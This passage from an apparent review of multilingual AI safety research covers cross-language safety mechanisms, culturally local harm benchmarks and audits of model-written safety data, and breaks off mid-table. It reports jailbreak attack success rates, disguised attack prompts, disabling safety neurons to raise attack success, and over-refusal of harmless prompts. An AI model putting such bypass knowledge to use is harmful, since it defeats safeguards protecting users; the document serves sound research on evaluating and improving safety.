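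This is causal evidence for shared components. The paper calls the damage comparable to that from disabling each language's full set of safety neurons, but disabling the full sets added 26 to 37 points. Much of the mechanism may therefore lie outside the overlap with English.

In the same paper, training only the English safety neurons on translated examples lowered Llama's attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.5% to 2.2%. Training an equal number of random neurons on the same data lowered it to 13.1%, so much of the gain came from the data rather than the choice of neurons.

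*Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found more overlap. It identified safety neurons separately in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, the lowest-resource language of the six, and kept those that appeared in all six lists. These shared neurons made up 0.12–0.15% of the neurons analysed. Disabling them raised Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate from 16.4% to 69.1%, close to the 76.8% from disabling each language's full list. The study examined feed-forward layers and ranked neurons differently, which may explain the larger overlap.

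Detecting harm and writing a refusal may also depend on different parts of a model. In Sarvam-30B's middle layers, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly parallel (cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction). When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm signal throughout the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Detection therefore appears to be shared across these languages, and it causally affects refusal.

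The later layers looked much more language-specific. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 small subnetworks, called "experts". In the middle of the model, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. At the end of the model, at most two were. Kompella and Mahajan regard this as a possible cause of the safety gap, but the evidence is correlational.

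In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found a similar pattern in three smaller models and eight languages, none of them low-resource. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that are each active only occasionally. In two of the models, languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but the features that best predicted whether a reply would be harmful were in the late layers.

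Their interventions showed that safety can be hard to separate from language. Replacing Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones reduced the share of output lines in Vietnamese by 61 percentage points in Qwen2.5, but by less than one point in Llama.

### Evidence for separation

Oppong and colleagues studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated questions from an English safety dataset, had native speakers correct the translations, and then had native speakers write a localised version of each question.

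The retained component was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model reported in full, for both literal and localised prompts. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. The component was negative in half of the combinations. By contrast, the directions for literal and localised prompts were nearly parallel within each language, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996.

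Part of that last similarity comes from the method, because both directions start from the same average of harmless prompts. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and warn that the tokenizer's heavy splitting of words, especially in Amharic, may distort the activations before any safety mechanism acts.

Aziz and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scored each prompt by its position along a harm direction computed from ten high-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time (an AUROC above 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). Even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above chance. The models thus seemed to contain information about harm even where they rarely refused.

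The two results can both be true. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 6 along the English direction, and take these invented scores:

| | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Difference of averages | AUROC | Refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0, 1, 2 | 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hausa | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 1, 1.2, 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |

The retained component for Hausa is 1/10. The harmful prompts still rank above all the harmless ones, but none comes near the threshold. The AUROC measures only the ranking, while the retained component measures the size of the signal. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

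They then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to calibrate a classifier that determines when to strengthen the harm signal. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

This is good causal evidence that the models had a usable signal, but it doesn't fully support the paper's title. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures (93.7%) were prompts that the classifier had mistaken for harmless. In about two thirds of Qwen's, the classifier had labelled the prompt correctly, but the model answered it despite the stronger signal.

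Differences in signal size can't explain the negative values, though. In Llama, harmful Amharic prompts lay slightly further from the English harm direction than harmless ones did. In a test like that of Aziz and colleagues, this should have produced an AUROC below 0.5, but they report none that low.

The choice of layer may be one reason. Aziz and colleagues picked the most effective layer for each model, while Oppong and colleagues report their main results for layer 16 throughout. In the Qwen2.5-14B study, the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one at the standard layer but aligned more closely with it in later layers.

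The harmless prompts matter as well. Those in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones. Balani and Panda trained a classifier on English activations and compared such easy cases with XSTest, a dataset whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones (asking how to kill a computer process, for instance). These are some of the AUROC values for Qwen2.5-7B:

| | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
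|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Results were similar for a second model, Aya Expanse 8B. In the lowest-resource languages, much of the apparent signal for harm may therefore come from differences in topic or phrasing.

Balani and Panda argue that bad translation is unlikely to explain the drop. They translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals, and Telugu scored about as well as Vietnamese, whose AUROC barely changed. But this check can miss errors that a native speaker would notice. If a translator renders "kill" in "kill a process" with the Telugu word for taking a life, the back-translation will match the original, even though the Telugu prompt has become strange or even threatening. XSTest is full of such wordplay.

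### Different harms or different measures?

It would be convenient if the studies that find sharing measured global harm and those that find separation measured local harm. They don't divide this way. PolyRefuse and MultiJail consist of translated requests, mostly about widely recognised dangers. Oppong and colleagues' localised prompts are rewritten versions of English questions, so they too mostly describe global harms in a local setting. (A small set of Twi prompts drew on questions from African communities.)

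The studies use different languages, layers, harmless prompts and measures. Together, they suggest that a model can use the same internal signal for harm across languages it knows well, and that this signal is weaker and less specific in languages such as Amharic. It is still unclear how much of the signal remains in those languages.

None of this shows whether a model has any signal that the question about the Badjao is harmful. A shared mechanism could help only if the model had learned that somewhere. If the mechanism comes from English examples, it may also spread English judgements about what counts as harm, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for their own training method.

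### What this implies for machine-written refusals

When a generator writes safety demonstrations in Hausa, it uses the same parameters that produce its own replies in Hausa. If it complies with a harmful request or refuses in broken Hausa, a model trained on that demonstration with SFT learns to do the same.

Some steps of this argument have direct support. The refusal gap is well documented, and native speakers who read the replies in Oppong and colleagues' study also reported serious language problems. AfriqueQwen copied prompts and inserted Bible verses in Twi, and Qwen2.5 produced corrupted Amharic script. But fluent output can also be unsafe. Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

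Some evidence also suggests that training a model on another model's poor refusals can make it less safe. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers trained smaller multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, attack success rates rose by up to 16.6 percentage points. The researchers attributed this to ambiguous refusals, and filtering them out made the increase smaller.

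That experiment doesn't show that the bad refusals came from gaps in the generator's command of a language. The full chain of causes, from a weak harm signal in Hausa to worse Hausa training data to a less safe model, has been argued but not demonstrated. A direct test would be to train some copies of a model on native speakers' refusals to a set of Hausa prompts, train other copies on refusals to the same prompts by generators with known gaps in Hausa, and compare how safe the copies are.

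Developers can also break the chain by using a much larger generator than the models in these studies, by having the generator write refusals in English and translate them, or by telling it that a prompt is harmful and asking for a refusal. With the last method, the generator no longer has to detect the harm, but it still has to write good Hausa. This method also works only for prompts that somebody has already identified as harmful, and identifying a local harm may take a person who knows the place.

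## Benchmarks built around local harms: what translated prompts miss

Because translated test sets mostly leave out local harms, researchers have begun to build benchmarks from the laws, institutions and customs of particular countries. These benchmarks reveal failures that translated prompts can't. But language models proposed much of their material, and the prompts native speakers wrote weren't always the hardest.

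### Five kinds of local harm

Local harms vary a good deal, and they call for different answers from a model:

- Some requests express prejudice against a local group, like the question about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. A good answer challenges the premise.
- Some crimes depend on a local institution. Many South Korean tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit, or *jeonse*, instead of monthly rent, and swindlers target these deposits. A model should refuse to help, but first it has to know what jeonse is.
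- Slurs and coded words depend on context. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, radio broadcasts called Tutsi people *inyenzi*, "cockroaches". The same word is harmless in a question about kitchen pests.
- A taboo can hide in an innocent request. Someone in Türkiye may mention in passing that they will throw away old bread, which many people there find disrespectful. A visitor to France may want to thank a host with chrysanthemums, which signify death there. The model should help and point out the problem.
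- Some acts are illegal only in certain places, such as insulting the royal family in Thailand. (Raters disagree about whether such a law should decide what counts as harm.)

Localisation can get close to some of these. An editor who thought of it could turn an English prompt about rental fraud into one about jeonse. But the bread taboo has no counterpart in the usual English test sets, and attack success rates don't apply to it because nobody is attacking the model and refusal would be the wrong response.

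### Building XL-SafetyBench

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to test several of these kinds together. It tested 37 models on 5,500 cases from ten countries, using one main language for each: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India (in Hindi), Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the languages is low-resource, so the results mostly concern local knowledge rather than a weak command of the language.

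Each country has 450 attack prompts. A model with web search proposed country-specific types of harm in five broad categories, such as crime and discrimination, and a second model screened them. Two native speakers then rated the seven remaining types in each category. The best five from each category, plus 25 types that are the same for every country, made 50 types per country. For each type, models wrote 16 requests in the local language and kept the best four, from which the native speakers chose three. An automated process then disguised each request in three ways, keeping only disguises that had worked against one of three older models, two from OpenAI and one from Google.

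The other 100 cases per country test taboos. A model searched for local customs and wrote short requests in which somebody is about to break one without realising it. The native speakers chose 20 of these requests. Another model then worked each taboo into six longer requests about something else, such as a budget or an itinerary, and the native speakers picked five of the six.

Of the 20 native speakers, ten were co-authors and ten were freelancers. All had a degree and had lived in the country for at least 15 years. They worked as checkers and had little left to decide by the last step, where they dropped only one request in four and one scenario in six. The instructions for finding taboos excluded any found in three or more other countries. This rule keeps each country's taboos distinct, but it favours local curiosities over offences that people across a region would take seriously.

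### Resisting attacks and noticing taboos

XL-SafetyBench has three metrics. The attack success rate counts any harmful help, even if it is partial or indirect. The neutral-safe rate is the share of attack prompts that lead to non-engagement. For the taboos, the cultural sensitivity rate is

$$\frac{\text{relevant replies that point out the taboo}}{\text{all relevant replies}}$$

Leaving out irrelevant replies keeps a failure to understand the scenario from counting as cultural ignorance. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. It agreed with native speakers on 82.9% of a sample of attack replies and 87.6% of a sample of taboo replies, which is good enough for differences as large as these (all figures are percentages):

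| | Attack success | Taboo noticed when asked directly | Taboo noticed as an incidental detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.8 | 90.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.9 | 87.9 | 72.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | 83.9 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 92.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 84.9 | 64.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 58.8 | 11.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8 | 69.8 | 13.8 |
| Average of all ten frontier models | 44.8 | 83.2 | 49.9 |

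The attack success rates are far above what ordinary users would encounter, because every prompt had already succeeded against an older model. The choice of older models may also make GPT and Gemini look worse than they should. It can't explain the gap between Claude and Mistral Large 3, since neither company's models were used to select the prompts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected more taboos than any other model but gave harmful help in 43.4% of the attacks. Grok 4.20 resisted attacks better than Gemini but detected only a third as many taboos. Across all ten models, those that resisted attacks better tended to detect more taboos (the correlation between attack success and cultural sensitivity was −0.74), but three models with public weights account for most of that correlation. Among the seven closed models, it was −0.27, which could easily be chance with so few models.

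Reporting two scores also makes sense in principle, because a model should refuse an attack but, in the bread scenario, should plan the budget and mention the bread. An average would hide which of these a model gets wrong.

On average, attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time for country-specific types of harm and 44.2% for the shared types. Choi and colleagues point out that prompts for the shared types also mention local banks and apps, so both groups are partly local. Selecting only prompts that had already worked on an older model probably shrinks the difference too. The comparison is therefore a weak test of whether local crimes are harder for models to refuse, but it gives little support to the idea.

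### Incoherent replies that look safe

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 local models, each built by a company or institute for one of the nine countries other than the United States. Across these models, attack success and non-engagement had a correlation of −0.81. The researchers take this as a sign that attacks on several of the models rarely succeed because the models don't understand the prompts.

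Part of the correlation is structural, because each reply is classed as either harmful, a refusal or non-engagement, and the three shares add up to 100%. Suppose half of each model's harmless replies are non-engagement. Models with attack success of 20%, 50% and 80% would then have non-engagement of 40%, 25% and 10%. The correlation would be −1, even though no model's harmless replies were more incoherent than another's.

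It is more informative to ask what share of a model's harmless replies were non-engagement. The last column below works this out from the published rates:

| | Attack success | Non-engagement | Refusal | Non-engagement as a share of harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0 | 62.9 | 29.1 | 68 |
| Param2-17B (India) | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 | 96 |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 | 2 |
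| EXAONE-236B (South Korea) | 45.6 | 3.6 | 50.8 | 7 |
| LLM-JP-4-32B (Japan) | 59.3 | 39.6 | 1.1 | 97 |

Param2 had a lower attack success rate than Sarvam, but it almost never refused. CroissantLLM had the lowest attack success rate of all, which may reflect poor comprehension, since it scored 21.6% on a four-option knowledge test in French, below the 25% expected from guessing. LLM-JP scored 77.6% on the same test in Japanese, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain its result.

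### Knowing a custom without acting on it

The frontier models recognised a taboo 83.2% of the time when it was the subject of a short question, but only 49.9% of the time when it was an incidental detail in a longer request. Every model did worse on the longer requests, and Grok 4.20 dropped by 58.5 points. Because the two formats also differ in framing and length, inattention to detail may explain only part of the drop. Either way, a test made up of short, direct questions about customs would greatly overestimate how often these models warn users.

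The language of the scenario mattered surprisingly little. Across seven countries, the average cultural sensitivity rate was 47.5% in both English and the local language. Models did slightly better in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, and slightly better in the local language for the three European countries.

Training mainly on local text did not guarantee that models detected taboos either. A.X-K1, a large Korean model, did nearly as well as GPT-5.4 on the knowledge test in Korean (82.4% against 84.6%), but it detected 7% of the Korean taboos, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4. The best of the 27 local models reached 30%.

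*AdaCultureSafe* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) directly studied the link between knowledge and behaviour. The team collected 4,800 descriptions of customs in 22 countries from China's foreign ministry and two guides to other cultures. They used the model Qwen3-max to turn these into 24,000 multiple-choice questions about the customs and 24,000 requests that disparage them from an outsider's viewpoint. Four annotators checked the items, but the paper doesn't describe the annotators as natives of the countries, and the requests aren't in the local languages.

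Three small models answered 81–89% of the knowledge questions correctly, but their respect scores averaged only 54–60 out of 100. Knowing more about a custom had almost no correlation with answering respectfully. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each custom had only about five questions and the models got most of them right, so their knowledge scores varied little. In a second, more persuasive experiment, Kang and colleagues put false information about customs into the prompt. The models' knowledge scores collapsed, but their respect scores didn't fall.

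They then used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to prefer answers that were respectful and drew on knowledge of the custom. Respect rose by 12.0 points on average. The training examples all concerned Chinese customs, yet respect rose by at least 9.5 points in every country, and by only 12.6 for China. The model therefore seems to have learned to treat customs in general with respect, but not much about particular ones, since its knowledge scores barely moved. Respect also isn't quite the same as safety. A Vietnamese reformer who wants help with an essay against ancestor worship may be better served by an answer that scores badly on respect.

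### Are prompts by native speakers harder?

None of this shows what native authors add, because models wrote the items in both benchmarks. The nearest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. They tested how well 20 models can label prompts as safe or harmful, using Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Every item also has an English version. The benchmark has three parts:

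- The translated part takes 600 items from three English benchmarks. Annotators edited the machine translations and could make the wording ruder where that sounded more natural.
- For the native-written part, annotators from each country chose 1,338 cultural topics in all and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them, in English and in their own language.
- The part on things not to do starts from lists of frowned-upon acts in each country. Templates turned these into requests for instructions, encouragement or misleading content. Four annotators labelled each item, and those without a clear majority became "sensitive".

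The score in the next table is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how reliably a model ranks harmful prompts above safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 100, and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of prompts that are harmful.

| | Translated: English | Translated: local | Native-written: English | Native-written: local | Things not to do: English | Things not to do: local |
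|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 92.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 65.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 84.7 | 46.0 | 32.4 |

The native-written prompts were easier than the translated ones, though for Llama Guard 4 there was almost no difference in the local languages. Native authorship alone therefore doesn't make a test hard. Native authors may still add something, because the gap could come from the instructions they were given. The guidelines let them write anything on the topic, and people asked for an unsafe prompt may well write an obviously unsafe one, while some of the English benchmarks contain deliberately disguised prompts.

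The prompts about things not to do were much harder, even in English. Since the English versions remove the language barrier, the difficulty must come from the content or the labels. Some of the drop in scores arises because the test counts sensitive prompts as safe, which lowers the share of harmful prompts and therefore the score that guessing would get. Tasawong and colleagues also removed requests that GPT-4o had refused to answer, which were presumably the most blatant. Even so, a model plausibly needs local knowledge for this part of the test, but could often do without it in the native-written part.

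On average, switching from English to the local language lowered the score by 5.7 points in the translated part, 6.1 in the native-written part and 5.4 for the things not to do. The similarity of these drops suggests that language and local knowledge are separate problems. A guard model with better Burmese would still have to learn what people in Myanmar find unacceptable.

### Five varieties in Indonesia

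*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) combines text written by native speakers with machine-generated text. Based on discussions with experts, it adds types of harm that the usual English lists lack. These include misuse of Pancasila (Indonesia's state philosophy) to justify abuses, support for regional separatism, one-sided accounts of disputed history, and claims that present the supernatural as proven fact.

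The researchers wrote 321 prompts about these harms by hand, and the model QwQ-32B used them as examples to produce more. After manual checks, there were 1,042 prompts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 would have been stronger generators, but their safety filters blocked the work. Another 1,472 prompts are translations from English that a native speaker corrected and localised. In some of these, the name DeShawn became Slamet and Africans became Papuans. The second change redirects a prejudice towards an Indonesian group, and it takes a local to judge whether Indonesians actually hold that prejudice.

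Native speakers also edited versions of 500 prompts written in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Models built for Indonesia often gave unsafe answers, especially to the colloquial and regional versions. Each version of a prompt has the same content, so the subject matter can't explain that difference. Testing only in formal Indonesian, which translation services normally produce, therefore makes models look safer than many Indonesians would find them. Fine-tuning one model on the other 2,014 prompts, with answers by GPT-4o, made it safer without reducing its performance on Indonesian benchmarks.

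LinguaSafe, another mixed benchmark from 2025, shows how much correction a translation can need. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes how LinguaSafe combined machine translation, adaptation by a model and human revision. This reduced the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. The list of harms still came from Western sources. LinguaSafe also measures over-refusal. Claude gave fewer unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but was oversensitive more often.

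### Benchmarks for African languages

The benchmarks for African languages cover languages with far less available text. They rely heavily on English drafts and machine translation, even where local people supplied the ideas.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written for an earlier project led by Google. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how a model should behave. Two other models wrote conversations that follow or break the rules, and Google Translate translated everything into African languages.

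Four native speakers checked 20 translated items each, in Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa. The researchers used these checks to set a cut-off for an automatic score of translation quality, which then filtered the rest. This left the fewest test items in the languages with the worst translations. All 435 Swahili items passed, but only 98 of 388 in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja did, and Tumbuka dropped out entirely.

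The models had to classify whether a conversation broke the rules. They were graded by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. DeepSeek-3.1 scored 98.4 when the rules and conversation were both in English, 83.1 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 80.6 when both were. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, an OpenAI guard model that takes its rules from the prompt, the corresponding scores were 95.1, 81.5 and 52.0.

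Each test item supplies the local rules, so the high English scores show that models can apply those rules, but not that they would know them unprompted. This is fairly encouraging for developers. Local experts could write rules instead of thousands of training examples, and keeping the rules in English would avoid some of the loss.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gave native speakers a larger part in the checking. The benchmark covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Grok 3 invented English-language scenarios set in the relevant countries and wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each. The team used it because other models had lacked recent local information or had refused the task. For each language, three native speakers judged whether the scenarios were plausible and authentic, and three labelled the prompts as safe or unsafe.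 Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and annotators reviewed and revised them. This arrangement was chosen partly because it spared people some exposure to harmful material.

Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% F1 or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in the African languages. Guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while other guard models flagged too many harmless prompts. General-purpose commercial models did much better. Naming the type of harm was harder for every model, and none reached 60%.

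Azime and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate answers from ten models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0 for safety in English and 32.2 in the African languages, and its language-quality score fell from 74.1 to 8.4. Many of its harmless replies were simply too poor to help anyone, which the paper calls incidental non-assistance. GPT-5.6 Luna did best, scoring 96.7 for safety in the African languages, but the judge is from the same model family and may favour answers like its own.

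After training on the new data, a guard model with 270 million parameters did about as well as ones up to 30 times larger. Supervised fine-tuning on prompts and answers raised the score of Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, from 75.5% to 86.8% at recognising unsafe prompts in the African languages. It also replaced much of the incidental non-assistance with proper refusals. Adding the label and type of harm to each training example helped Tiny Aya Earth less than prompts and answers alone, and made a second model's answers worse.

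The test scenarios didn't appear in the training data, but Grok 3 wrote both sets and Google Translate translated them. Part of the gain may come from the model learning how Grok 3 phrases unsafe requests. Testing on prompts that Hausa or Wolof speakers wrote without either tool would show how much of the gain remains.

*TukaBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that comes closer to this. Human data collectors wrote its new prompts, though again in English, and the prompts were then localised into seven African languages. GPT-5.2 was used only to remove prompts that it refused trivially.

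### Who had the first word

The construction of these benchmarks limits which of the five kinds of local harm they can contain:

| | Who wrote the first draft | Language of the first draft | Main role of native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL-SafetyBench | Models | Local language | Checkers |
| AdaCultureSafe | Model | Not the local languages | None described |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, native-written part | Native speakers | English and local language | Authors |
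| IndoSafety, Indonesian harms | Researchers, then a model | Indonesian | Authors and checkers |
| UbuntuGuard | African experts, then models | English | Authors of the starting questions, a few checkers |
| AfriGuard | Model | English | Checkers and editors |
| TukaBench, new prompts | Human data collectors | English | Translation and localisation |

A prompt drafted in English can describe ethnic tensions in Nigeria or a fraud that uses a Kenyan payment service. It is unlikely to contain a Hausa slur, a pun or a proverb used as a threat, because these depend on the wording of the local language. Translation won't add them unless an editor happens to think of one. The three African benchmarks are therefore likely to have gaps in slurs and coded words, even though their scenarios are local. The models used to build XL-SafetyBench wrote in the local languages and were instructed to use slang,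 but they could supply only slang they had learned in training.

Mustafa and Wu found a similar pattern in a review of 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Native speakers or native-language sources supplied all the data for eight of the 37, and another 25 combined native, translated and synthetic material. On a scale from 0 to 2, the safety benchmarks averaged 0.81 for locally derived types of harm and 0.44 for dialects and for mixing languages within a sentence. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that test general abilities.

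These scores are rough. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors agreed well about local types of harm (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly about whether the data was native (0.21). They have since tightened the definitions. Both had studied these benchmarks, so their frequent disagreement suggests that the field uses the word "native" loosely.

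The review also concludes that native-authored benchmarks consistently expose weaknesses that translated ones miss, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The review cites LinguaSafe and IndoSafety, which both contain a lot of translated or generated material, and results on the native-written prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench suggest the opposite.

The case for native authors is stronger when it rests on the subjects they choose. For the benchmark BengaliMoralBench, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items on matters such as etiquette during power cuts and the difference between zakat, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity. A translator working from an English ethics test would have had no reason to write about either. However, a dataset written entirely by native speakers can still miss local harms. The 110 Arabic speakers who wrote prompts for AraSafe came from eight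 countries, but about two thirds were from Egypt, so Moroccan or Iraqi harms could be missing.

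## Audits of safety data written by models

A benchmark may need only a few thousand prompts, but training sets are often far larger. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) used about 870,000 samples per language to train guard models for Southeast Asia. No team of native speakers could realistically write that many, so models wrote them and people checked a small sample. Such audits have found most model-written safety data acceptable, with clear exceptions in languages such as Burmese. They reveal much less about which harms the data leaves out, because auditors see only what the models wrote.

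### How one example can go wrong

Suppose a developer wants safety demonstrations in Sundanese, a regional language of Indonesia with about 34 million speakers. The developer starts with an invented English red-team prompt: "Write a group-chat message making fun of Brittany because her family uses food stamps." Errors can enter at six stages before the prompt becomes a Sundanese training example.

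The developer first chooses a category of harm, in this case bullying, and such categories often come from English datasets. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a guard model for 100 languages. They trained it on an English dataset and its machine translations into 12 other languages, then tested it on English benchmarks and their machine translations. If the English categories omit a harm, so do the training data and the tests, and a high score can't reveal the gap. Sundanese, for instance, has levels of politeness, so a speaker can insult an elder by using the coarse form of an ordinary word. An English list of harms is unlikely to include that.

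A generator's safety training may interfere with writing harmful prompts, which is partly why Azime and colleagues used Grok 3 for AfriGuard. A developer can therefore end up with the most compliant generator instead of the most fluent one. Generated prompts can also be too uniform. Harmful ones are often commands and harmless ones questions, so a guard model may learn to recognise commands instead of harm. Tasawong and colleagues removed samples that a simple classifier could label confidently from their words, ignoring word order, which cut their data from 1 million to 870,000 samples per language.

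The answer should decline to mock Brittany and could offer to help with something kinder. The likely fault is a stiff refusal, such as a paragraph of policy language where a Sundanese teenager would expect a short, friendly reply. It isn't clear how common this is, because auditors check prompts more than answers. The raters of MSafeTemp, the multilingual corpus by Neuwinger and colleagues, never saw the answers, even though SFT trains a model to imitate them. SEA-Guard's auditors did check answers, but a guard model learns only to label answers, not to write them.

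A developer who has worked in English up to this point then translates the data, and translation models can refuse too. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, reports that Llama 3.1 8B declined to translate some toxic text into English. After fine-tuning for translation, it no longer refused in any of the five languages that annotators checked. But the fine-tuning could make toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

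Translation can also soften hostile language. *DetoxLLM* (2024) machine-translated toxic English texts into eight languages and back, and the back-translated texts scored low for toxicity in all eight cases. The hostility could have been lost in either direction. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes the same problem in work on Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. Giving the model expert-checked examples is a partial remedy. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), a model given 10 to 20 such examples produced translations of Singlish that scored about as well as human-verified ones on similarity of meaning, though that measure may not detect a milder tone.

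Suppose a translation turns "making fun of Brittany" into "joking with Brittany". The prompt is now harmless, but it is still labeled "harmful" and paired with a refusal. Training on it would teach the model to refuse friendly jokes, so a softened translation can cause over-refusal as well as hide the original insult.

A literal translation keeps American details, such as a character named Brittany or a reference to food stamps. Names are easy to replace, and *Multi-SFT* (2026), a collection of training data for European languages, describes swapping the names of American characters for French, German, Italian and Spanish ones. Its Italian and German safety prompts began as English red-team prompts because the source dataset had none in those languages.

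Replacing institutions and customs takes more knowledge. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo adapt English quiz questions to Indonesia, and it used the Komodo dragon as a replacement very often. It replaced "bald eagle" with the Javan hawk-eagle in Indonesian, but in Sundanese it invented a creature whose name means "eagle flower". In a trial of direct adaptation from English to Sundanese, 90% of the samples contained errors. A newer model would probably do better, but the same tendency to reuse familiar local details could lead it to set every example about a bullied Sundanese child in a rice field.

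Finally, the results are filtered by a model judge, which also makes mistakes. In early versions of the MSafeTemp pipeline, the judge sometimes described a prompt as harmful in its reasoning and then returned the opposite verdict. A separate grammar check raised mostly false alarms in German and sometimes introduced new mistakes, so Neuwinger and colleagues dropped it. In *DIWALI* (2025), a study of adapting texts to Indian culture, model judges rated cultural relevance higher than human raters did. In a study of Bashkir, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), the judges' language scores barely correlated with those of native speakers (0.16). A judge could therefore easily pass the softened prompt about Brittany.

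### MSafeTemp: one template, many prompts

MSafeTemp is designed to avoid several of these faults by separating the form of a request from the words that make it harmful. A model replaces those words with labelled slots, so the prompt about Brittany might become "Write a group-chat message ⟨act⟩ ⟨person⟩ because of ⟨reason⟩". The generator, Gemma 4 31B, then translates the text around the slots and writes two paraphrases. It is less likely to refuse this template, since nothing in it is harmful yet. A different model judges the results.

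Each template then has three kinds of filling:

- Generic harmful fills, such as mocking a classmate because of her family's poverty. Five fills for each of the three templates give up to 15 harmful prompts per original and language.
- Harmless fills, such as congratulating a classmate because of her exam results. These produce a harmless twin with nearly the same wording, which is useful for measuring over-refusal.
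- Local fills from a "cultural card", a list of groups, institutions, events and charged terms for each language. Gemma wrote the cards and a Gemini model checked them. Neuwinger and colleagues reviewed only those for a few languages they knew.

2,500 English prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset became 1.84 million validated prompts in 44 languages, of which 1.47 million are for training. Another 200 prompts from the HarmBench test set became a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages.

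The judge accepted about 99% of the generic harmful prompts but only 52% of the harmless twins in the WildGuard part. Only 28% of the WildGuard templates had a slot that a local name could plausibly fill, so localised prompts make up only 5% of the corpus. Zulu has none because it has no cultural card.

The generic fills are varied, and none accounts for more than 1% of a language's harmful fills. The local fills come from much smaller lists, with 19 entries for Swahili and 68 for Thai, so the same names recur often. The 1.84 million prompts come from only 2,500 originals, an average of over 700 variations on each, so the method adds many new wordings but few new kinds of harm.

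Neuwinger and colleagues used the HarmBench part to compare English, translated and localised prompts in eight open models. In the next table, the English prompts went through the same templates as the others, and all figures are percentages:

| | Harmful answers: English | Harmful answers: translated | Harmful answers: localised | Over-refusal |
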